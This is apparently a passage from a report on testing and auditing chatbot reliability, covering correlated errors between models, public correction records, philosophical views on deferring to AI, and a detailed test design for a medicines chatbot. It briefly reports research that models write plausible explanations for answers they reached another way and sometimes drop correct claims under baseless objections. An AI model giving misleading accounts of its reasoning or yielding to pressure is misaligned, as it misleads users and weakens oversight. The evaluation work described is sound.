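Another option is to ask a different model. Suppose each of two models is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 10% × 10% = 1% of questions. If their errors have a correlation of ρ, and each has an error rate of p, the share is

P(both wrong) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

With a correlation of 0.5, this is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5%.

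| Correlation of errors | Both models wrong | Second model wrong when the first is |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10% |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | 32.5% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55% |
| 0.75 | 7.75% | 77.5% |
| 1 | 10% | 100% |

On a yes-or-no question, two models that are both wrong give the same answer, so comparing their answers doesn't reveal the error. With more options, they may make different mistakes, and their disagreement then shows the reader that at least one is wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time.

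Models with the same developer or architecture tended to make more similar errors. But larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies, so choosing two leading models from rival developers doesn't guarantee that their errors will be independent.

In Thelwall's results for the 161 retracted papers, GPT-OSS, Gemma 3 and DeepSeek-R1 tended to miss the same retractions. All three missed 125 of them, compared with about 98 if their errors had been independent. The correlations between the models' errors, calculated from his published counts, are 0.78 for GPT-OSS and Gemma 3, 0.59 for Gemma 3 and DeepSeek-R1, and 0.58 for GPT-OSS and DeepSeek-R1.

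A reader who asked only GPT-OSS would have learned of 29 retractions. Asking the other two models as well, and accepting a warning from any of the three, would have raised the total to 36. The predicted total would have been 63 if the models' failures were independent. Instead, the models tended to fail on the same papers, probably in part because some retractions received much more publicity than others.

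A second check is more useful when it uses different evidence from the first. Three models without web access might all get the cheetah claim wrong, but opening the journal's page would settle it in a minute. A second model can also help if it searches a reliable database of retractions, because its answer then depends less on what both models learned in training.

### Proposals for public correction records

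*Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) proposes rules for AI agents that carry out and publish research. One proposal is a revisable record, which would list a claim's publication separately from its current standing and link each correction to later work that depended on the claim. In the case of the forged cheetah, the record would still show the original paper, but a reader or an AI agent following a citation would learn that the species did not exist.

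Under other proposals, reviewers would come from different operators and, where possible, different model families, and would record their judgments before seeing anyone else's. The record would name the model behind each contribution, so that if one model turned out to make a particular mistake, people could find other work likely to contain it. Someone who disputed an editor's decision could appeal to an independent reviewer. Agents would earn rewards for replications and well-founded challenges as well as for new papers.

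Törnberg runs MoltJournal, an experimental journal for AI agents that applies several of these rules and keeps a public log of its decisions. He presents it as an illustration and has not yet shown that it corrects errors better than an ordinary journal. He warns that rewards for criticism could encourage pointless challenges, and that appeals might repeat the biases of the original decision.

The proposals concern research agents, but a public record for chatbots could use the same principles. An entry for the cheetah claim could give the question, the false answer, the evidence against it, the model versions affected and the date of any repair. Because answers to the same question vary, the entry would also need to show how many times the question had been asked again since the repair and how often the error came back. Full Fact plans to publish all the results of its daily tests, which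 would supply part of this history for the questions it asks. Developers would still have to investigate the errors and notify the users who received them.

A list of false answers can also spread them. Thelwall and colleagues mostly described the retracted claims indirectly, to avoid adding new copies of possible falsehoods to the scientific record. A correction record would have to repeat some false answers so that people could recognize the errors. It should keep each false answer and its correction in the same short passage, because a search system may give a model only a few lines of the page.

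## Which tests a model should pass before people rely on it

Many people already treat chatbots as authorities, accepting their answers without checking them. Philosophers disagree about what a source needs to deserve such trust. Some think a good record is enough, as it is for a thermometer. Others think the source must also give reasons, take responsibility for its statements and be open to challenge. The two views require different tests.

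### The case for relying on a good record

*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) describes an argument philosophers first made about human authorities. Suppose a source is right on 95% of yes-or-no questions and its user on 70%, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on 32% of the questions, and the source will be right in 89% of those cases, so a user who overrules it on a hunch will usually replace a right answer with a wrong one.

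Users don't need to know how a source works to have reason to trust it. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, argue that a medical algorithm's reliability gives people reason to trust its results, even if nobody can follow its calculations. Ratti and Zuchowski, in *Can We Test AI Like We Test Drugs?*, discuss London's 2019 argument that doctors likewise rely on drugs they can't fully explain because trials have shown that the drugs work.

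Ratti and Zuchowski describe a similar trial of AI by Lang and colleagues, who randomly assigned 80,033 women to two groups for breast cancer screening. Two people read each scan in one group, while a person and an AI system read each scan in the other. Early results showed similar cancer detection rates, and the group with AI required much less staff time.

Human experts can also be hard to follow. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, examines an argument by the philosopher Amber Ross that people reasonably defer to experts whose reasoning they can't assess, so AI need not always be transparent either. Ross sets three minimum conditions for deferring to an opaque model:

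- Neither people nor a transparent model have done the task on the same scale.
- No transparent model could do it in practice.
- Nobody can explain the opaque model in the time available.

A chatbot that answers questions about medicines might fail the second condition, because a searchable database of official leaflets could answer many of the same questions.

The philosopher Duede argues that past success cannot by itself justify believing that a deep learning model is reliable. Ratti and Zuchowski warn that a model may have learned a shortcut, such as a mark on a scan that happens to appear with disease in the test images but not elsewhere. They add that the world may change. For example, a program that recognizes COVID-19 by its early symptoms will do worse once new variants cause different symptoms. A developer can also replace the model behind a chatbot overnight, whereas a drug stays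 the same after its trial.

Bell objects that if reliability were enough to make something an authority, a tree's rings would be an authority on the tree's age. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) similarly denies that accuracy gives an AI system genuine expertise, while Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, argue that AI could be both an instrument and an expert. But a forester can rely on tree rings whether or not they count as an authority. It matters more to users whether being able to ask for reasons, hold someone responsible and challenge an answer protects them in ways that a good track record can't.

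### The case for reasons, responsibility and challenge

In *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, Hila (2024) argues that a society needs two standards of knowledge. Most people must rely on trustworthy sources, as commuters rely on the engineers who designed a bridge. But some people must also understand why the engineering rules are right, or nobody could improve them. Hila argues that language models pass on information without access to the reasons behind it. If professionals stop learning those reasons because the model is usually right, fewer people will be able to catch its mistakes.

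Somebody must be able to trace a model's answer to its evidence, though not every user must understand every answer. The model's own explanation may not be enough. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) points out that models can write a plausible explanation for an answer they reached in another way. The researchers, who work at Google, propose an audit trail that lists the evidence, the tools the system used and the conditions under which its conclusion would no longer hold. For the dose of a medicine, the trail could link to the official product information and note that people with kidney disease need a lower dose.

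An organization must also take responsibility for a model's errors, because a model can't pay compensation or lose a professional license. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that accountable judgment depends on institutions in which people can demand reasons and somebody is responsible for mistakes.

*Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?* is about AI that detects and suppresses misinformation, but parts of its argument also apply to chatbots. Designers can't tell whether their system works without knowing which claims are false, and they can't know that without trusting some other fallible process. They can also test only a very small sample of the system's decisions. Drawing on Mill, the paper therefore recommends treating AI as one fallible source among many, whose claims people can dispute in public.

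A few hundred randomly chosen answers can be enough to show that a chatbot's error rate is low, whether it gives a thousand answers or a billion. But they can't show which of the other answers are wrong, or how the chatbot handles kinds of questions that the testers left out. Outside critics may find those errors, but public debate can also fail because, according to the paper, a persuasive minority can convince the majority of something false. Debate is also slow, so a patient who is given the wrong dose may take it that day, before anyone corrects the answer.

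| Requirement | Tests it calls for |
|---|---|
| A good record | Error rate and calibration on new questions, comparison with other sources, and new tests after every change |
| Reasons | Whether the cited source supports each claim |
| Responsibility | Time to repair an error, and notice to the people it affected |
| Openness to challenge | Whether right answers survive objections and wrong ones don't |

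A chatbot whose answers many people use without checking should pass all these tests, because each detects failures that the others miss. In *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026) likewise argue that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient, and that users must be able to inspect, question and contest answers. They do not say how much of each is enough, so testers have to set the pass marks themselves.

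### Defining the service and the cost of an error

Suppose a health organization wants to offer a chatbot that answers questions about common medicines. It first writes down what the service covers, such as doses, side effects, interactions, storage and missed doses for 500 medicines. It also specifies who the service is for (adults who speak English, Polish or Urdu) and which questions it should decline, such as those about children's doses. Marchal and colleagues recommend agreeing on the required competence for each subject before wide release. Otherwise, a developer could see the results and then choose a standard that the system meets.

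The organization then estimates the harm from errors. If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right answer does good, the penalty formula gives a confidence threshold of 90%. Answers about maximum doses may need a higher threshold than answers about storage.

The formula assumes that declining has no value, but this depends on what the user does next. If the value of declining is v, the service should answer only when its probability of being right, p, satisfies

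p − 9(1 − p) > v, or p > (9 + v)/10

If the user would otherwise ask a pharmacist who is right 99% of the time, that advice is worth 0.99 − 9 × 0.01 = 0.9. If waiting for it reduces its value by 0.4, v is 0.5 and the threshold rises to 95%. If the user would otherwise go to an online forum that is right 85% of the time, v is −0.5 and the threshold falls to 85%.

The rest of this example keeps the 90% threshold. Since an answer at exactly 90% only breaks even, the service could handle answers in three ways:

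- **Below 90%:** decline and refer the user to a pharmacist.
- **From 90% to just under 99%:** answer, but tell the user to check before acting.
- **99% or higher:** answer with a link to the evidence, and label the answer "high confidence".

If the service is well calibrated, fewer than 1% of the high-confidence answers will be wrong.

### Choosing and grading the questions

Testers should draw most questions at random from those people have asked, for example on a medicines helpline, with personal details removed. Common questions will then appear in the test as often as they do in real use. Testers should check for rare but dangerous errors with a separate set of questions and report those results separately, because a random sample would contain too few such questions.

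The test also needs enough questions of the kinds that often cause trouble:

- **Vague:** "Can I drink alcohol with it?", with no medicine named. The service should ask which one.
- **False premise:** "Why did the regulator ban this medicine?", about one that is still on sale.
- **Recent:** a question about a safety warning from the previous week.
- **Out of scope:** a question about a child's dose, which the service should decline.

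Pharmacists should write down the right response to each question before they see the chatbot's. Two of them should then grade each of the chatbot's responses independently, and a third should settle disagreements. The official information they use may be wrong or out of date, so the testers should publish disputed questions after the test and let outsiders challenge the grades.

Testers should use the complete product, including its web search, instructions and filters, because a good model can still give a wrong answer if the search finds an old leaflet. They should record the model version. Marchal and colleagues also recommend testing whether a system stays accurate as information changes. When a regulator lowers a maximum dose, for example, testers can ask the same questions before and after the change and see how long the system keeps giving the old figure.

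### How many answers to test

Testers need about 300 high-confidence answers with no errors to show that fewer than 1% of such answers are wrong. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) explains the rule of thumb for surgeons that gives this number. If an event has not happened in n cases, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n.

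To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of a model's answers are wrong, a test needs at least 299 answers with no errors. If 1% of answers were wrong, the chance of finding no errors in 299 would be 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%. Notes from the University of York use a two-sided interval, which allows only a 2.5% chance and raises the number to 368.

A good service can easily fail this test, because a single error is enough to fail it. Allowing a few errors requires a larger sample but gives a good service a better chance of passing. In every row of this table, a service that gets 1% of its answers wrong has at most a 5% chance of passing.

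| Errors allowed | Answers needed | Chance of passing if 0.5% are wrong | Chance of passing if 0.1% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% | 97% |
| 3 | 773 | 46% | 99% |

Testers have to choose a row before they start. If they test 299 answers and let themselves add 174 more after finding one error, a service that gets 1% of answers wrong has nearly an 8% chance of passing instead of 5%. Engineers face the same problem when they test products. Under a standard from ASTM, a technical standards organization, the test plan sets both the sample size and the maximum number of failures.

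A stricter target requires testing far more answers. Showing 99.9% reliability takes 2,995 items without a failure, according to the documentation for `reliability`, a software package for engineers. Testers might set that target for answers about fatal interactions.

The calculation assumes that the answers are a random sample and that their errors are independent, so ten rewordings of one question do not count as ten questions. It also assumes perfect grading. If the pharmacists miss one error in five and find none in 299 answers, the results show only that the error rate is below about 1.25%.

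Each combination of topic and language needs its own sample, because a model can do well on average but badly in one group. Five topics in three languages make 15 groups. If testers required 299 correct answers out of 299 in each group, even a model that got only 0.1% of answers wrong would have about a 1% chance of passing in all 15. With 773 answers and up to three errors allowed per group, that chance is 89%. But this requires 11,595 graded answers, or nearly 1,000 hours of work if each takes five minutes. An organization that can't grade that many should start with fewer topics and languages.

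Answers given with 90% to 99% confidence need a calibration check. If 300 of these answers have an average confidence of 95%, a well-calibrated model should get about 15 wrong, and the number would usually fall between 8 and 22. More than 22 errors would suggest overconfidence.

Testers should also report coverage and selective risk for every group. A service that declined 60% of Urdu questions might pass the error test for that language but be of little use to its speakers, so each group also needs a minimum coverage.

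### Testing readers against the alternatives

The decisions people make with a chatbot need a separate test, because earlier experiments found that people using a chatbot can do much worse than the chatbot alone. Testers could randomly assign volunteers to use the chatbot, the official website or a pharmacist's helpline, then ask what they would do in realistic situations, such as after missing a tablet. If 70% of website users decide correctly, testers would need about 300 people in each group to detect a rise to 80% with the chatbot.

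Testers should make some of the chatbot's answers in this test wrong on purpose, so that they can measure how often volunteers accept right answers and reject wrong ones. They must tell the volunteers the right answers afterward. Karnatak and colleagues note that such results don't show why a volunteer accepted an answer. The volunteer may have checked the evidence or simply liked the layout. Testers should also ask volunteers to open the cited source and judge whether it supports the claim.

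If the chatbot displays its reasoning, some volunteers should see a version without it. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes research in which people judged witnesses by how confident they seemed, even when their accounts contained contradictions or faulty logic. Displayed reasoning might similarly make a wrong answer more convincing.

Readers also need to know when to stop relying on the service. Lange suggests that people withhold trust from an AI system in four cases:

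- The question is outside the system's tested subject.
- There is evidence of bias or repeated errors.
- A comparably reliable source disagrees.
- The user knows something that the system probably did not consider.

Users can recognize the first two cases only if the organization publishes what the testers covered and which errors they found. The reader test should check whether people find and understand that information.

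### Testing how the service responds to objections

In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) provide a starting point for testing how models respond to challenges. They had 14 models answer questions in seven fields, then responded to the answers with objections such as "That's baseless" or "You're not qualified to advise on this." Across 32,340 replies to these objections, the models kept their original claim in 65%, softened it in 18%, dropped it in 15% and replaced it in 1.5%.

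An apology was a poor sign that a model had changed its answer. The models apologized in a third of their replies but kept the original claim in 59% of those. The share of replies in which a model dropped its claim ranged from 0.8% for GPT-5.2 to 40% for a small DeepSeek model.

These figures can't show which model responded best, because the categories don't include whether the original answer was right. Keeping a right answer is good, but keeping a wrong one is not. For the medicines service, testers could take 200 right answers and 200 wrong ones, and raise three kinds of objection to each:

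- **No evidence:** "I don't think that's right." The service should keep its right answers. It may recheck any answer, but the objection alone shouldn't change it.
- **Good evidence:** a passage from current official information. The service should correct its wrong answers and keep its right ones.
- **Bad evidence:** an outdated leaflet or an invented study. The service should explain why this evidence does not settle the question.

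Testers should record only whether the service kept or dropped its claim. When two people sorted replies into Alnasser and colleagues' four categories, they agreed on only 69% of the replies, mostly because it was hard to judge how far a claim had changed.

When users challenged their health advice, the models referred them to an outside expert or source in 57% of replies. A model that isn't confident enough to give advice should make this referral in its first answer, because many users will never challenge it.

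### Testing corrections

A service that passes the main test may make too few errors for testers to evaluate its correction process. Testers can create errors in a private copy of the product, for example by adding a leaflet to its search index that gives the maximum daily dose of an invented medicine as 40 milligrams instead of 20. This produces errors from search, but testers also need real errors that come from the model itself.

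**Time to repair.** The testers report 40 wrong answers through the ordinary feedback form, without saying who they are. They also report 40 right answers as wrong, to check that staff don't change them by mistake. They record how long it takes for a person to review each report, for the service to stop giving the wrong answer, and for it to give the right one. Blocking an answer is often faster than repairing it, so the organization could promise to block dangerous errors within 24 hours and repair them within a week. Testers should publish both the median and the longest delay.

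**Whether the repair lasts.** Testers ask about the corrected dose 300 times, using 20 wordings in each of three languages and repeating each question five times. If the model gives the old 40-milligram answer even once, the repair has failed. If it never does, the repair works well for these wordings, but the repeated attempts aren't independent enough to guarantee that the old answer would appear less than 1% of the time with other wordings.

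The testers also ask related questions. After the correction, the service should warn someone who wants to take two 15-milligram tablets in a day, because the total is above the limit. The doses it gives for other medicines should stay the same. The testers repeat all these questions after every update and monthly between updates, because the documents in a search index can change without announcement.

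To test whether users are notified of a corrected error, the testers set up 100 accounts that receive the wrong dose and 100 that receive the right one. After the repair, they count how many accounts in each group get a notice and how long it takes. A good notice gives the old answer and the new one, and tells people what to do if they have already taken too much. False alarms sent to people who received the right answer could teach users to ignore later warnings.

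The organization could send these notices without searching private chats. The app would store a reference number for each answer on the user's phone and check it against a public list of withdrawn answers, so the organization wouldn't need to know who had asked.

### Repeating the tests after updates

A new model can change any answer, so it should go through the full test again, with new questions because the developer may have tuned the service to the old ones. A smaller change, such as a revised instruction, may need only the dangerous questions and the past errors, if the results match the earlier ones.

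Between updates, pharmacists can grade a random sample of answers each month. If the error rate among high-confidence answers rises to 3%, a sample of 100 of them has a 95% chance of including at least one error. One error is a reason to test a larger sample, though it does not prove that the service has become worse.

### Existing rules and standards

Rules for medical devices cover parts of this procedure, but they don't apply to many chatbots. In the European Union and the United States, whether software counts as a medical device depends largely on the purpose its maker states. A company that sells a program for calculating insulin doses generally needs to show that the program is safe and works. A general chatbot can often calculate the same doses without meeting that requirement, because its developer does not sell it for medical use.

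Manufacturers of software that does count as a device must report serious incidents to regulators and tell customers about dangerous faults. These duties resemble the tests of repair and notice, but the customer may be a hospital, which may not know which patients or doctors saw a particular wrong answer. The US Food and Drug Administration can also approve planned software changes in advance if the manufacturer explains how it will test them, which is close to repeating the tests after each update.

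The European Union's AI Act sets further duties for systems it classes as high-risk, which take effect in stages. Developers must state how accurate these systems are, monitor them in use, correct faults and report serious incidents. The Act does not set a general maximum error rate or require systems to state calibrated confidence. A chatbot that gives the public information about medicines, taxes or voting isn't automatically high-risk. The Act also requires chatbots to make clear that users are dealing with a machine, but this doesn't help users judge whether an answer is correct.

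Voluntary standards are broader but less specific. Certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, shows that an organization has procedures for handling risks, not that its chatbot's answers are right. According to *Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?*, Australia's AI Ethics Framework was the first to make contestability a core principle. How people can contest an AI system's decision depends on the setting, so each service has to work out the details.

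The procedure for the medicines service therefore requires more than these rules do, particularly on calibration, readers' decisions and notice to individuals. Lange expects few current AI systems to meet even a shorter list of requirements: sustained accuracy, continuing checks, and a way for users to notice when they should not rely on the system. He thinks some narrow medical imaging systems come closest, because they go through clinical testing and doctors can question unusual results.

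### Who could audit the service

An auditor needs medical knowledge, access to the complete product and no financial interest in the result, and no single kind of organization obviously has all three.

| Possible auditor | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Medicines regulator | May have legal power to demand records | Would grade answers against information it approved itself |
| Private certification body | Experience with assessing medical devices | The manufacturer usually chooses and pays it |
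| University or hospital pharmacists | Can grade answers and run trials with readers | Cannot demand private records |
| Outside testers such as Full Fact | Can question the public version without permission | Cannot see who received a wrong answer |

University pharmacists could write the questions, keep them secret and grade the answers, while a regulator could inspect the records of repairs and notices. Outside testers could keep questioning the public version between audits. A health service or a public fund should pay for the audit, so that the developer can't choose a more lenient auditor.

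The auditors should publish failed tests as well as successful ones. Each report should give the date, the model version, the number of answers and errors in every group, and the subjects and languages that the test left out. A Polish speaker could then see, for example, that the service's Polish answers about side effects had passed but that nobody had yet tested those about interactions.
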